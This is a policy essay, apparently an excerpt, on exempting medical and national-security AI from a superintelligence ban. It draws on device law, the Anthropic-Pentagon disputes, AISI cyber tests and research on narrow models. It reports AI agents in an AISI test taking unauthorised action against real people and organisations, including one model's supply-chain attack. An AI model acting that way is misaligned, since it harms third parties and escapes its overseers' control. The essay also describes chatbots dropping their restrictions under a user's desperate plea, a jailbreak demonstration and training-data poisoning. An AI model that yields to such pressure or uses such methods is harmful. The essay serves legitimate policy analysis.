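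The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle, which the FDA has long left alone. The National Law Review reports that the new version extends this approach to some products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or blood oxygen. A chatbot that comments on a user's sleep and exercise would probably count as a wellness product, but one that tells the user how to treat diabetes probably would not.

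### Can instructions keep a chatbot within the rules?

A developer could try to avoid medical device law by telling a general model not to act like a device. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether this works, using versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

Each conversation began with an instruction that the model was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation. The instruction allowed the model to support a professional's judgement but not to give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency, and finally pleaded as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran each of five scenarios (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose) five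 times, which gave 25 answers per model for each request. They then repeated everything with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instruction.

| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answers | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without the examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, instruction only | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, instruction and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

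The extra examples did not reliably help. When the intern pleaded, Llama-3 broke the rules about twice as often with the examples as without them. Some of the device-like advice, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, was suitable for any bystander, while some, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician.

The emergency result is partly due to the FDA's rule, which treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a professional has no time to check its output. Almost any useful answer about a cardiac arrest therefore breaks the instruction, and a model that obeyed would have to withhold help from a professional whose patient was dying. GPT-4's 100% result is evidence that instructions are a poor way to limit a general model, but it doesn't show that the model's advice was bad.

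Weissman and colleagues go further and call all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their list of selected answers, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an opioid overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

The study is small and its models are old. More recent research has mostly measured whether chatbots warn their users, so it doesn't settle whether newer models would follow the FDA's rules more closely. Medical disclaimers in answers about imaging exams became much rarer between 2022 and 2025, according to research led by Roxana Daneshjou at Stanford and reported in Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models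 on back pain and found disclaimers in 83% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no disclaimers when the questions included images. Interpreting medical images is also the task that the FDA most firmly treats as the work of a device.

### Approved products with a language model inside

Engineers can separate the general model from the medical decision. UpDoc, an American company, did this in an app that helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk to a language model by voice or text, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan their doctor sets. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes the FDA's clearance of the app as narrow for this reason.

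The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 as substantially equivalent to an existing device. It placed the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators, under a regulation written for software that predicts lung function. The company announced the clearance only in June 2026 and called the product the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing language models.

This design reduces the harm the language model can do to a patient but doesn't eliminate it. If the model misheard a glucose reading and passed it on, the algorithm could work as intended and still calculate the wrong dose. The design also leaves the model as general as before. FDA reviewers assess whether the insulin advice is safe, not whether the same model could hack a computer when used in another product, so their clearance would be a poor reason to exempt the model from a ban on dangerous general systems.

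As of January 2026, Prof. Valmed was the only system built on a language model that the EU had classed as a medical device for decisions about individual patients, according to *Blocking the Reflection*, a paper on mental health technology.

The FDA has been slower to decide about therapy chatbots. Their conversation is the treatment, so engineers can't hand the clinical part to a fixed algorithm. The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that can only advise it, discussed generative AI devices in general at its first meeting in November 2024 and generative AI for mental health a year later.

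### Two European laws for one device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also relies on intended purpose, which it defines by the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A disclaimer may therefore protect a chatbot's maker better in Europe than in the United States, where the FDA can consider a wider range of evidence. Consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not carry the CE mark that a medical device needs.

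Once software is a device, Rule 11 sets its risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in Class III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. A tumour detector would probably be in Class IIb or III, because a missed cancer can kill. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to check products. Almost all medical software is in at least Class IIa, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*.

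The AI Act adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law also requires an outside body to assess it. The maker must manage AI-specific risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. The developer of a general-purpose model has separate duties, so if one company builds a tumour detector on another's model, the two could answer to different authorities.

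Device makers said the AI Act duplicated device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would also have exempted medical devices from most of the AI Act's duties. The Council and Parliament rejected the exemption on 7 May 2026, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, had wanted legislators to put all AI requirements for devices into device law.

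Under the compromise in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, medical devices remain subject to both AI and device rules, while machinery moves to a largely separate regime. Medical device makers have more time to comply, and the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection so that makers can skip the duplicate duty.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
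|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support and wellness | Current, but not legally binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force |
| AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices | Adopted, but apply only from 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's list of duplicate duties that makers can skip | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Wider revision of EU device law, including Rule 11 | Proposed in December 2025 and still under negotiation in May 2026 |

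A type of device on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design. This could discourage the maker from replacing the general model inside the device with a newer and safer one.

The proposed revision of Rule 11 would not make general chatbots easier to classify. COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health software, complains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. For example, a chatbot that lists three possible diagnoses informs the doctor's decision, but it arguably drives that decision if the doctor always picks the first one.

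Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that officially adopted a general chatbot for diagnosis could therefore take on those duties for a model it did not build and can't inspect. An individual doctor who used the chatbot informally would probably not trigger the rule.

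### Three ways to close the gap

**One option is to regulate what the product does.** The Petrie-Flom Center's approach would make ChatGPT Health a medical device because of how people use it. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) makes a similar case for any chatbot with therapy-like functions, and cites documented harms that include suicides. But if answering medical questions made a chatbot a medical device, every general chatbot would be one. Because general models do almost everything, regulators of law, finance and aviation could claim authority over them too. Developers might respond by blocking all health questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a doctor. It seems more workable to treat a product as medical only when its maker adds features for health, such as uploading records. That rule would cover ChatGPT Health but not ordinary ChatGPT or doctors who use it.

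One option is to license the general model. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could create a category for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a particular disease. They also mention a proposal to authorise companies with good safety practices instead of examining each product. Such a licence would match the way doctors use chatbots. But they concede that nobody knows the best way to test a system with so many uses, and that approving a company gives uncertain guarantees about its product.

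If a system makes no serious errors in *n* independent tests, a statistical rule of thumb lets evaluators be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for one medical problem would take 3,000 cases without a serious error. Testing 500 problems separately to the same standard would take 1.5 million, and evaluators might have to start again when the developer updated the model. They could test fewer cases if success on one problem predicted success on the others, but that is a risky assumption because general models have uneven abilities.

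A licence would also do little to separate medical AI from general AI. The licensed model would still be a general system, and its developer could argue that banning it would take an approved medical product away from patients.

**Regulators could approve only products built on the model.** The FDA and European regulators already do this with UpDoc and Prof. Valmed. Evaluators can test a product with one purpose, and its maker can put fixed rules around the parts that matter most. But doctors who want a broader answer can still use a general chatbot, which is often cheaper and more flexible, and neither regulator would know. Regulators would probably have to combine this approach with the narrower version of the first option, so that companies couldn't avoid approval by adding a disclaimer to a product they plainly built for health.

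### Laboratories and drug discovery

Medical device law covers software that helps to diagnose or treat patients, but mostly not the research that campaigners have in mind when they talk about curing diseases. A chemist who uses AlphaFold to look for a drug target isn't treating anyone, so no medical regulator has to approve AlphaFold. Regulators instead assess any resulting drug, using laboratory studies and clinical trials.

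The same model can be a medical device in one use and not in another. A biologist can use Evo 2 to study mutations in BRCA1 without involving the FDA. If a company sold the same function to clinics for interpreting a patient's genes, that function would be a device, because the agency counts genetic sequences as patterns under the first of its four conditions.

The AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 2 excludes systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and the 2026 amendments did not change this. For other drug-discovery software, the law firm Osborne Clarke explains that when a company's duties apply depends on whether the system is part of a regulated product or has one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Those uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not designing molecules.

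This arrangement is reasonable for protecting patients, since a useless molecule will usually fail before it reaches a pharmacy. It does nothing about misuse, because a person who designs a virus won't submit it for a clinical trial. It also makes it harder to draft an exemption from a ban on superintelligence. An exemption for authorised medical devices would be easy to check, but it would cover the tumour detector and not biological design models. An exemption for "medical research" would include those models, but no medical regulator currently decides which AI models qualify.

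## Can national security be given its own category?

Legislators can exempt national security in a single sentence by naming a purpose or a group of agencies, and several laws already do. But a ban on superintelligence has to distinguish between kinds of system, which an exemption based on user or purpose doesn't do. In 2026 American armed forces and intelligence agencies used versions of the same general-purpose models as everybody else, and the hacking ability that alarmed governments appeared in those models, not in specialised military ones. A security exemption would therefore exempt the organisations best able to build a dangerous system and the companies that supply them.

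### Exempting a purpose

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion applies to any type of user, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for governing the use of military force.

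The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion considerably. Under the same recital, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although an army may use that system for military purposes without following the Act's rules. If an army lends a purely military system to the police, the police must bring it into compliance. So a firm that sells an agent for finding software flaws to both banks and a defence ministry must follow whatever rules the Act sets for such a product, and only the ministry's own use is exempt.

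The exclusion refers to AI "systems" and does not mention general-purpose models, which the Act regulates separately. A developer that sells a model in Europe must therefore still document and test it, even if some of its customers are armies. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a general-purpose model that a company trains only for an army.

Purposes can also overlap. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, notes that negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stage of talks, and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A camera system that looks for a known terrorist in a crowd arguably serves both. The Act might cover it when the police run it but not when an intelligence service does.

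The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence more fully than national security. National defence is entirely outside its scope. Countries may also exempt activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. The convention does not provide for inspections to check that they do.

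American policy goes further than an exemption and orders agencies to adopt AI quickly. President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, and the Secretary of War must update the rules on autonomous weapons. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise government contractors, add that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

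NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the new text mentions these rights but gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. The replacement also shows the risk of exempting "authorised national security uses" from a ban, since each president could decide what that meant by issuing a new memorandum.

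### Which models do the agencies use?

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for government work. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI on classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Annett and Giordano describe plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. All of these are general-purpose models, and a soldier may use one for anything from summarising a supply contract to analysing intelligence.

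Unlike medical regulators, the Pentagon does not let a maker's stated purpose determine how a product may be used. Defense One (2026) reported in January that a new Pentagon strategy required every contract for AI services to include the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days. A supplier under such a contract can't sell a general model for logistics and forbid its use in choosing targets. An exemption from a ban based on stated purpose would therefore not separate specialised security AI from general systems, because the stated purpose would be any lawful use.

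### Anthropic's two disputes with the government

Anthropic rejected this principle. In its negotiations with the Pentagon, it wanted to keep contractual limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The dispute threatened a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A separate dispute over export controls began while the first was still in court.

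| Date in 2026 | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls the company a supply-chain risk | Military contractors have to cut commercial ties with Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes formal decisions under two different statutes | Anthropic challenges them in two courts |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, grants a preliminary injunction | The court blocks the challenged measures for the time being |
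| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdraws both models from all customers |
| Late June | The government lets more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 | Partial return |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide after the government relaxes the controls | The export dispute ends |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic | A permanent block on one supply-chain designation |
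| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rules against Anthropic by two votes to one | The other designation stays in force |
| By 13 November | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case | Pending at that date |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company had no access to its models after delivery, although officials had argued that it might. She noted that, days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought this proposal treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

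The appeals court applied a different statute, which it interpreted as requiring no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the majority believed that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could never access the model again. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out a military operation under consideration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

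The appeals court's reasoning complicates efforts to separate security AI from general AI. Developers train every leading model to refuse some requests, mostly with the public in mind, and those refusals remain when the military uses the model. If a refusal is a security risk, agencies have a reason to demand general models without refusals, or to commission their own. Either way, the state would hold a system as general as the public version, with fewer restraints.

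### The June export controls

The US government's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the order to a suspected "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which someone essentially asked Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that the flaws were few, minor and already known, and that defenders use the same ability every day to keep systems safe.

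This account comes from a company with an interest in defending its product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But if the account is roughly right, officials withdrew a general model because it could do the work of a good security engineer. The order affected doctors who used Fable as much as hackers, because both used the same model.

The government then distinguished between users rather than between systems. It first restored access to Mythos for selected American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that when Anthropic announced the wider return, it also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Similarly, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress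 cites a report that officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

In February the government punished Anthropic for placing too many limits on Claude, and in June it acted because Fable's limits seemed too weak. These positions are consistent if the government wants to give American agencies the strongest models without restrictions and keep those models from rivals. A security exemption from a ban on superintelligence would make that arrangement law.

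US security agencies now also define a class of AI models by skill. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the voluntary testing programme the White House ordered on 2 June relies on a classified test of cyber abilities. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model meets the standard. A secret standard is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be a poor basis for a ban with prison sentences, because people need to know what the law forbids. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Bullock also wants a statute. He argues that export controls were not designed for frontier AI and gave Anthropic no due process.

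### Hacking skill in general models

Cybersecurity is the hardest field to exempt, because the most capable tools are general-purpose models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly AI's ability to attack networks has grown. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network, whose designers had not deliberately left a way through.

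Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the change from no successes to 23 out of 23 within a few model releases is too large for the test's weaknesses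 to explain, since GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network.

OpenAI's assessment is consistent with AISI's results. OpenAI's highest risk level, "Critical", includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

Skill at cyber attacks seems to come with general progress in AI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy, without specific training. Products sold for security work can also come from this general progress. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to vetted experts,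 as a modified version of another OpenAI model. An exemption for "security AI" would have to cover such models or leave out the best tools.

Defenders need these models as much as attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests that organisations use AI to strengthen their systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response. In July AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. A law can distinguish this work from an attack only by what somebody does with a flaw, not by the model that found it.

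An exemption for government agencies alone would also leave out most defenders, since hospitals, banks and water companies run their own networks. They might soon face attackers with comparable tools. AISI found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, reserving such skill for the state would preserve its advantage for less than a year.

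### Separate models for the armed forces

An exemption would be much easier to write if armed forces used their own models. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued for this kind of separation in *Mind the Gap* (2024), though to make military systems safer, not to make a ban workable. They thought policymakers had focused too much on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected its existing military uses, such as surveillance and finding targets.

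Commercial models are trained on enormous amounts of personal data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued that nobody can reliably prevent this data from contributing to surveillance and targeting, so adversaries who get hold of a commercial model may gain a military capability too. They also warned that a commercial model gives adversaries new ways to attack the military systems connected to it. They could, for instance, plant material on the public web that ends up in the model's training data. The three concluded that military AI and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial models.

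Later research supports part of their case. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that such "data poisoning" may be easier than people had believed. The D.C. appeals court started from a similar premise, that a supplier's training choices can affect military operations, though it was worried about refusals rather than enemy sabotage.

American policy has nevertheless moved towards using commercial models on classified networks, probably because the best models are commercial. A military developer that trained only on vetted data would have much less data, and its model would probably be weaker. The armed forces would also have to pay for repeated training runs to keep up, whereas commercial developers spread that cost over many customers.

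Separation would help with narrow military tools comparable to tumour detectors, such as a program that recognises tanks in satellite images. An army can train such a program on its own pictures, and a ban on superintelligence would not need to cover it. Separation would do little about hacking, because commercial models would acquire the skill anyway. A separate general model for the armed forces might even be worse from the campaigners' point of view, because a highly capable system would then be developed in secret, without civilian customers or outside researchers to notice its faults.

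### A ban with a security exemption, or without one

Supporters of a ban have good reason to refuse a security exemption. Military and intelligence agencies have money, secrecy and a strong motive to build systems that can defeat an opponent. They also buy from the leading developers. If the exemption covered any type of entity, as the EU's wording does, a company could continue almost any project under a defence contract. A treaty with the same clause would stop companies from building superintelligence for customers while allowing governments to race to build it.

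State agencies can also lose control of AI. During a routine test of cyber skills in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through software or suppliers the victim relies on. AISI specialises in testing dangerous models and published what had happened, whereas an exempt intelligence agency might be less expert and less open.

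In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former defence secretary Des Browne treats a ban on superintelligence as a security measure. He calls on Britain to prohibit it at home and then assemble a coalition of states. On this view, a national security exemption makes no sense because a system that nobody can control is no use to an army.

The main argument for a security exemption is that states may not accept a ban without one. Negotiators excluded national security from both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention, which require far less of governments than a ban would. NSPM-11 commits the United States to seeking an advantage over every adversary. Governments also fear that a rival will cheat, and want to be able to recognise and resist whatever it builds. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI quotes the head of the National Security Agency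 as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" in hours. This example works against Miotti's own proposal, because an agency that has learned this about its networks is unlikely to give up the model that revealed it.

States have sometimes accepted prohibitions without a military exemption. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both bind armed forces. These precedents are only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union joined the biological convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years afterwards.

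The Chemical Weapons Convention is the more useful model for drafting, because it has no general exemption for security but allows defensive work. A country may keep up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. It must declare the facilities that make them and admit international inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly let each country keep a few declared systems for testing its own networks, with limits on their computing power and further training.

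AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons. Inspectors can weigh a stock of nerve agent, but a model is a file that can be copied and hidden on a few disks. An inspector who examined an AI hacking agent's records might also learn which flaws the country knew about in its rivals' systems, or its own. Governments would probably let outsiders check a data centre's computing power long before they let them see what the model running there had found.

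Another approach would be to exempt security agencies from the rules on hacking but not from the ban on superintelligence. The American bill and ControlAI's draft, which binds the British government as well as companies, both restrict hacking as a precursor to superintelligence, and intelligence agencies would probably resist that restriction most. Browne argues that no state gains from a system beyond anyone's control, but this argument does not cover a hacking agent that follows orders, which many states would find very useful. Legislators could let named agencies operate such agents under conditions, such as a licence that expires, an independent inspector with security clearance, and a duty to report loss of control.

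The weakness of this compromise is that hacking skill improves along with general ability. An agency allowed to train ever-better hacking agents would also be training ever-better general agents, so the exemption for a precursor could lead to the system the ban forbids. Limiting the exemption to using and testing existing models would reduce that risk. But agencies' tools might then fall behind those of a country that cheated, so agencies would probably agree only if they trusted the inspection of everyone else's data centres.

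## Can a strong specialised model be built without a general one?

Exemptions for medicine and security would be easier to write if the best tools in those fields were specialised from the start. Some already are, such as the leading models of proteins and genes, which biologists built from biological data, and the programs radiologists use, which were trained mainly on scans. But the tools that advise doctors in words are mostly language models trained on a wide range of text, and it is unclear whether anyone could make equally good ones without that broad training.

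### Why breadth can help with a narrow task

Michaud and colleagues investigated whether a specialised model must sometimes be trained on everything, even though it has no use for most of what a general model learns. In the task they invented, the input is a row of ones and zeros. Each of the first few digits is a switch for a different group of the later digits. If one switch is on, the network must determine whether its group contains an odd or an even number of ones. If several are on, it must do the same for all their groups combined. The network must also learn which digits belong to which switch.

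Suppose there are two switches, A and B, followed by the digits 101100. A stands for the first three digits and B for the last three.

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 2 | Even |
| B | 100 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 101100 | 3 | Odd |

The last answer follows from the other two, because an even number plus an odd number is odd. A network that has learned both simple tasks can therefore solve the hard one with a single extra step.

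The real experiment had four switches, each assigned its own group of four from 64 further digits. In the hard task, every switch was on, so the answer depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of this task and the four simple ones. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the hard task, typically in the first 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the hard task alone, and none learned it in two billion examples, although they saw five times as many examples of it as the first 40 did.

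In an odd-or-even task, a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits still does no better than a coin toss, because the last digit can reverse the answer, so small corrections during training don't reduce its errors. The simple tasks let a network find each group of four digits separately and then combine the results. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four digits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

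Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the hard task faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 times out of 40, against 19). This fits the explanation, since the second layer can combine what the first computes. But the explanation can't be complete, because networks with one hidden layer also did better on the mixture than on the hard task alone.

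Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large collection of text.

The result should also be read cautiously because the simple tasks that helped were all parts of the hard one. The experiment therefore supports teaching a network the components of its job, which a developer can often do within one field. A network that looks for tumours may well need to learn about healthy tissue, the edges of organs and the marks that a faulty scanner leaves, but the experiment does not suggest that it needs to learn unrelated subjects.

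### Cutting a general model down

If a skill does need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then keep only the part that does the wanted job. Michaud and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Pruning removes neurons, the simple units that make up a network, and then trains the rest a little more to repair the damage. The developer chooses which neurons to remove by estimating how much the errors on the wanted task would change without each one. Distillation trains a separate, smaller model to imitate the original's outputs, including the probability it gives to each possible answer.

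Pruning is hard because networks usually don't keep each skill in its own neurons. Training rewards correct answers, regardless of how skills are arranged inside the network. A network may also have to represent more features of the world than it has neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks.

This caused trouble even in small networks. The researchers trained some on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks, then pruned them to keep only the skill for one family. They removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, yet a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the random numbers used to start training. Extra training with a penalty that pushed each network to use fewer neurons solved the problem in this artificial setting. The researchers then couldn't recover the unwanted skill,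 however much or little they pruned.

The researchers then tried handwritten digits. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning generally met this standard with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could meet it reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

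The language experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and the narrow task was predicting Python code. The model quickly got worse as the researchers removed neurons, but brief further training on Python restored its performance, in one case after they had removed 80% of the neurons in the affected layers. For a given size and accuracy, pruning needed much less data than training a new model or distilling one from a larger Llama. After enough retraining, a model pruned at random did about as well as one pruned by relevance to Python, so there seems to have been no separate set of Python neurons to keep.

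These results are useful to a company that wants a cheaper coding model. They are less useful to a legislator who wants a harmless one, because Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned digit and language models could still do. "Narrow" here means good at one task, which doesn't rule out being good at others. (Removing chosen skills on purpose is a separate problem.)

Pruning also did better partly because it started from a model Meta had already paid to train. A law could let companies prune the general models that exist today, but the narrow versions would probably stop improving once nobody could train better general models.

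Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills or comes mainly from one underlying method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to move the useful ones into a smaller model. If the ability comes mainly from one method, a narrow model as strong as a general one would be hard to make, because the method that made it strong would also make it general.

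### Fields that can be learned from their own data

Some biological models were built without a general one. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, and from the sequences of related proteins in other species.

Predicting a protein's structure suits a specialised model because the input contains most of what determines the answer. A protein's sequence largely fixes its shape, and experiments can measure that shape, so the training data contain correct answers and not just expert opinions. Evolution provides further clues, because two positions in a protein that tend to change together from one species to another probably touch. A treatment decision, by contrast, may depend on the patient's other illnesses, the patient's wishes and information the doctor did not record, and two good specialists can disagree about it.

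AlphaGenome, a newer model from Google DeepMind, deals with the parts of DNA that don't code for proteins. These parts hold more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). Many of these variants change when and where a gene is active. The model takes a stretch of up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it, such as how active each gene is in a particular tissue. To judge a mutation, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the predictions.

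AlphaGenome trained on just two independent examples, the human and mouse genomes, as Kosiorek, one of its developers, noted in a talk named after the model. But each genome has roughly three billion letters, and public databases supplied 5,930 sets of measurements for humans and 1,128 for mice.

AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a mutation does. Several of those rivals were narrower models that predict only one kind of measurement. One of these, Pangolin, predicts only splicing (how a cell cuts and joins the copy of a gene), and it scored highest on one of the splicing tests. Avsec and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaGenome on one kind of measurement at a time. The full model was generally better, though one kind was enough for some tasks. This is a real counterpart to the odd-or-even experiment, and the additional kinds of measurement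 that helped all came from genomics.

The model performs poorly on stretches of DNA that control a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and its developers haven't yet tested it on the genomes of individual people. A more fundamental limit is that it predicts what a mutation does to molecules, not whether the person becomes ill. Illness also depends on development, environment and what the gene does in the body, none of which is in the training data.

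Evo 2 learned to judge mutations from DNA sequences alone, without laboratory measurements. According to the 2026 *Nature* version of Brixi and colleagues' paper, it needed no extra training for this purpose. The Arc Institute reports that one group later distilled Evo 2 into a compact model for studying how DNA folds, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. A developer can therefore make a very narrow model from a somewhat broader one that is also limited to biology.

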